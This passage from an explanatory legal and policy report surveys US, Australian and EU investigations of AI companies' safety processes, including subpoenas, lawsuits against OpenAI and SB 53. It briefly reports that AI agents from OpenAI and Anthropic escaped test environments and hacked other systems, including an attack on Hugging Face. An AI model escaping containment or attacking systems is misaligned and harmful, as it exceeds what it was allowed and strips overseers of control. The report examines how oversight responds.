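Six months later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, led a coalition of the same size in subpoenaing OpenAI. The coalition hasn't published the subpoena, so its contents are known only from press reports. *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026) lists advertising, user retention, health data, minors, older people and internal policies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) adds sycophancy, and The Next Web (2026) adds policies on safety testing before release. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". The subpoena gathers information and is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

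After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including any internal complaints or recommendations about safeguards for testing. They warned that a court could penalize OpenAI for losing evidence, and told it not to punish whistleblowers. They also demanded that it stop evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking, at least until it could show that it controlled them.

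Alabama then issued its own subpoena, which is public. The instructions in the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) are a good guide to what any company should be ready for:

- For each document, OpenAI must also produce every earlier version.
- If it has destroyed a document, it must explain who did so, when, how and why.
- If it withholds a document as legally privileged, it must list the author, the recipients, the date and the reason.
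- If it has nothing that answers a request, it must say so in writing.

Under the last instruction, a company with no escalation process could not stay silent and would have to confirm in a formal response that it has none.

One of Alabama's requests, which may do some harm, requires OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Alabama made this request a few weeks after signing the letter that told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. The state could have asked for the concerns first, with the names removed, and then requested only the names of the people it needed to interview.

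### Australia and the European Union

In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot companies (Character Technologies, Glimpse.AI, Chai Research and Chub AI). The notices required them to explain how they protect children from sexual conversations and from encouragement of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The commissioner could seek a penalty of up to 825,000 Australian dollars a day if a company didn't answer, but not if it truthfully described a bad process, because the government standards behind the questions are not themselves enforceable. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 impose some binding duties, such as age checks.

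Character Technologies, which had received the Australian notice, the FTC's order and the attorneys general's letter, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the company's technology to remain in use under license, with Disney opening the bidding at $20 million. U.S. bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits, but generally not government actions to enforce consumer-protection law. The government may still have difficulty collecting a fine. Evidence can also disappear when a company lays off the people who know where it is, so a regulator that expects a bankruptcy should secure the test records early.

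The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to require documents from anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. If the documents don't settle whether the company complied, the Commission can evaluate the model, using the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. It can order a company to add protections, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. The power to evaluate a model matters most because it lets the Commission repeat a company's test, while an American investigator with a subpoena mainly learns what the company wrote about it.

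The first cases may come soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. In the case of the attack on Hugging Face, the American attorneys general say OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a second, unreleased model. The exemption might cover the unreleased model, but it seems unlikely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

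### Four ways to judge a process

None of these regulators has published a scoring sheet. They request information mostly to find out whether a process exists, whether staff follow it, whether it was adequate given what the company knew, and whether the company's public statements match it.

Suppose Larkspur's website promises that "trained staff review every serious threat of violence within four hours", and a state attorney general investigates.

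| Question | What the investigator requests | What Larkspur's files show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the process exist? | The policy, its earlier versions and the staff rota | A written policy, approved in January |
| Do staff follow it? | A random sample of cases, with times | Reviewers opened 140 of 200 cases within four hours |
| Was it adequate to what Larkspur knew? | Staffing requests, complaints and incident reports | In March the head of safety asked for six more reviewers, citing missed deadlines, and got no reply |
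| Do public statements match? | Every version of the promise, and who approved it | Marketing repeated the promise in an advertisement in May |

Larkspur can easily prove that it has a policy, but that won't help it much. The 60 late cases are more serious, though the investigator should look at their pattern before judging them. If all 60 came from one week when the software failed, and reviewers opened each within five hours, the process is basically sound. If they are spread across every weekend, Larkspur has too few weekend staff.

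Whether a process was adequate is the hardest question to answer fairly, because almost any process looks inadequate after a shooting. The investigator has to ask what a sensible company would have done with the information it had at the time. Larkspur could plausibly have believed in February that four hours was achievable, but after the March memo, the company knew it was not.

The comparison with public statements is simpler because Larkspur chose and advertised the four-hour target, so the investigator doesn't have to decide whether it is a good one. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and the agency doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. "We aim to review serious threats within four hours" would be easier to defend, but perhaps not if the company had ignored a request for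 the staff it needed to meet that aim.

This focus on statements, like British Columbia's claim over OpenAI's promises, favors companies that say less. A competitor that promises nothing and reviews threats after three days may face less legal risk than Larkspur.

### Texas v. OpenAI

Texas has brought one of the most ambitious cases about safety statements. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Collin County state court on October 23, 2026 (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*).

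In its lawsuit, Texas alleges that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail to protect people, including children. *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an analysis by OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 of the state's 67-page petition. According to that analysis, the petition cites OpenAI's claims that it built ChatGPT with safety in mind and that the product includes protections for teenagers, and contrasts them with accounts of suicides, delusions, violence, and bad medical and financial advice.

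Paxton's office in Texas also accuses OpenAI of pursuing growth "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT". The public accounts contain little evidence of that knowledge. The petition opens with Altman's remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but he said this in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT existed, and was talking about AI in general. The remark shows little about what OpenAI knew when it described its protections for teenagers.

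Florida, which sued first, makes a more specific allegation about OpenAI's internal conduct. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with material from OpenAI's web page for parents, and its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." PPC Land (2026) counts ten legal claims, including negligence, public nuisance and deception. Curi reports that another group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14 over its statements about safety. The states still have to prove all of these allegations.

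Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its lawsuit against OpenAI (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The total depends on what the court counts as one violation. For example, the maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted 20 misleading advertisements, but $10 billion if it counted each of a million Texans who saw them.

The state also wants the court to make OpenAI:

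- bar minors from using ChatGPT
- get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models
- stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence

The approval requirement would go much further than SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois law, none of which requires a developer to get permission before each release. It would also apply to only one company.

OpenAI responded that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks. It said it wanted to work with Texas on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company". The statement didn't address individual allegations.

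One of several weak points in Texas's suit against OpenAI is that "built with safety in mind" is so vague that a judge may treat it as ordinary sales talk. The claim about protections for teenagers is more specific, and outsiders can test it. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in October, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The rating helps Texas, although OpenAI can reply that it didn't promise perfect protections.

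Texas also relies on the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's online safety. Most of it covers services where users have profiles, post content and interact with one another, which doesn't obviously describe a private conversation with ChatGPT. The petition also draws heavily on allegations in other people's lawsuits, and a lawsuit is not evidence that its allegations are true.

OpenAI may also question the state's motives. When Paxton sued, he was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff notes that Texas has taken no action against Musk over deepfake pornography made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, while California has opened an investigation. This doesn't make the allegations false, but it does give a judge reason to look closely at remedies aimed at a single company. Paxton's successor takes office in January and will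 decide how to pursue the case.

Texas would do best to focus on teenagers. For each specific promise OpenAI made to parents, it could test whether the product worked as promised at the time, and ask for internal documents showing whether the people who approved the promise knew if it did. Texas would then not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, or that OpenAI designed the product to do harm.

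### False statements under SB 53

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements is narrower than consumer-protection law. It covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how developers manage it and, for large developers, whether they follow their own frameworks. But the California Legislature didn't limit the ban to the documents the law requires, so it could cover statements in an interview, a blog post or testimony to legislators.

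The law's exception covers a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable. Suppose Larkspur's chief executive tells a conference that "we have never departed from our framework". She believes it, but she never asked the people who would know. Her statement was probably made in good faith but was probably not reasonable. If she had asked the head of audit that morning and received a mistaken answer, it would probably meet both conditions.

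A company can prepare for this by keeping a list of its public safety claims. Each entry needs an owner, the record that supports the claim, and a date to recheck it. When the auditor in the previous section found that customers were getting around Larkspur's one-hour limit, somebody should have looked up every page that mentioned the limit.

The attorney general can seek SB 53's usual penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the statute doesn't define a single violation, so a false sentence in a widely read system card might count as one violation or many. For the smallest company in this category, with annual revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is €15 million. A $1 million fine won't deter the largest developers, but a court's finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk might, because customers, investors and other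 regulators would read it.

Nobody can say how SB 53's rule on false statements works in practice. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that nobody can even say whether companies are complying with the law. The state and federal actions against OpenAI described above rest on consumer-protection and other older laws, not SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes California's decision not to require a report on the Hugging Face attack. That decision doesn't affect the rule on false statements. A company that has no duty to report an incident still may not mislead the public about what the incident revealed.

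An accusation from February 2026 shows what a first case might look like. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. A court would have to interpret the framework before deciding whether OpenAI had followed it. If the wording were genuinely ambiguous, OpenAI could also argue that its statements about compliance were reasonable. Vague wording therefore makes it harder to prove that a company broke its framework and helps the company defend its statements about compliance, which is another reason for regulators to insist on precise frameworks.

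California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has had more visible results with a different power, his office's supervision of charities. That power covers OpenAI because a nonprofit foundation controls the company. In September 2025, while he and Delaware's attorney general were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, they wrote to the company about the deaths of ChatGPT users and asked for more information on its safety precautions. The restructuring went ahead that October with conditions. Under one of them, the foundation's safety committee can require protections for a model or halt its release. The committee already had a similar power under OpenAI's own rules, but the company can no longer quietly withdraw it. Other states can't easily copy this approach because few companies are controlled by a charity.

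### Whether careful records help or hurt a company

Investigations like these create a dilemma for employees who put concerns in writing. The head of safety's March memo was what a good employee should write, but it is also the best evidence against Larkspur. If she had only raised the problem in conversation, the investigator might never have learned that the company knew.

Even if staff wrote less, as some managers will want, the case times would still show that reviewers missed the deadline, and the head of safety could still testify about the conversation. The company would also lose evidence for its own defense. To rely on SB 53's good-faith exception, it has to explain why a statement was reasonable, which is difficult without records of what it checked. Deleting files is worse, because a judge who finds that a company destroyed electronic evidence on purpose can tell the jury to assume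 that the evidence was unfavorable. A company may normally delete old records on a regular schedule, but it has to stop once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

The March memo hurts Larkspur mainly because nobody answered it. The chief executive could have replied within a week, hired three reviewers, paid an outside firm to cover weekends, and changed the website to say that reviews could take up to eight hours. The memo would then have helped show that the company noticed a problem and dealt with it. Even a refusal is easier to defend if it comes with a reason, such as evidence that faster software would help more than extra staff. A company should therefore treat an unanswered safety warning as an emergency in its own right, and check for unanswered warnings every month.

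US evidence law somewhat encourages companies to fix problems. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. The rule doesn't protect a memo written before the injury, so a company that documents a risk may be creating evidence against itself.

Companies often try to keep internal investigations confidential by sending everything through lawyers, but this doesn't always work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on what had gone wrong in a data breach. Lawyers had arranged the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons even without a lawsuit. An AI company that promises in its framework to investigate incidents will have the same difficulty, since it would struggle to claim that it investigated only because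 of a lawsuit.

User conversations can become evidence too. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in their copyright case. This month, in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI failed to show that the federal law on stored communications covers ChatGPT.

Courts have said little on the central question of whether a company's process was good enough, because the cases have tended to settle or are still at an early stage. The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The attorneys general cited the order in their December letter.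 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury in that case saw the company's records or decided whether it had done enough.
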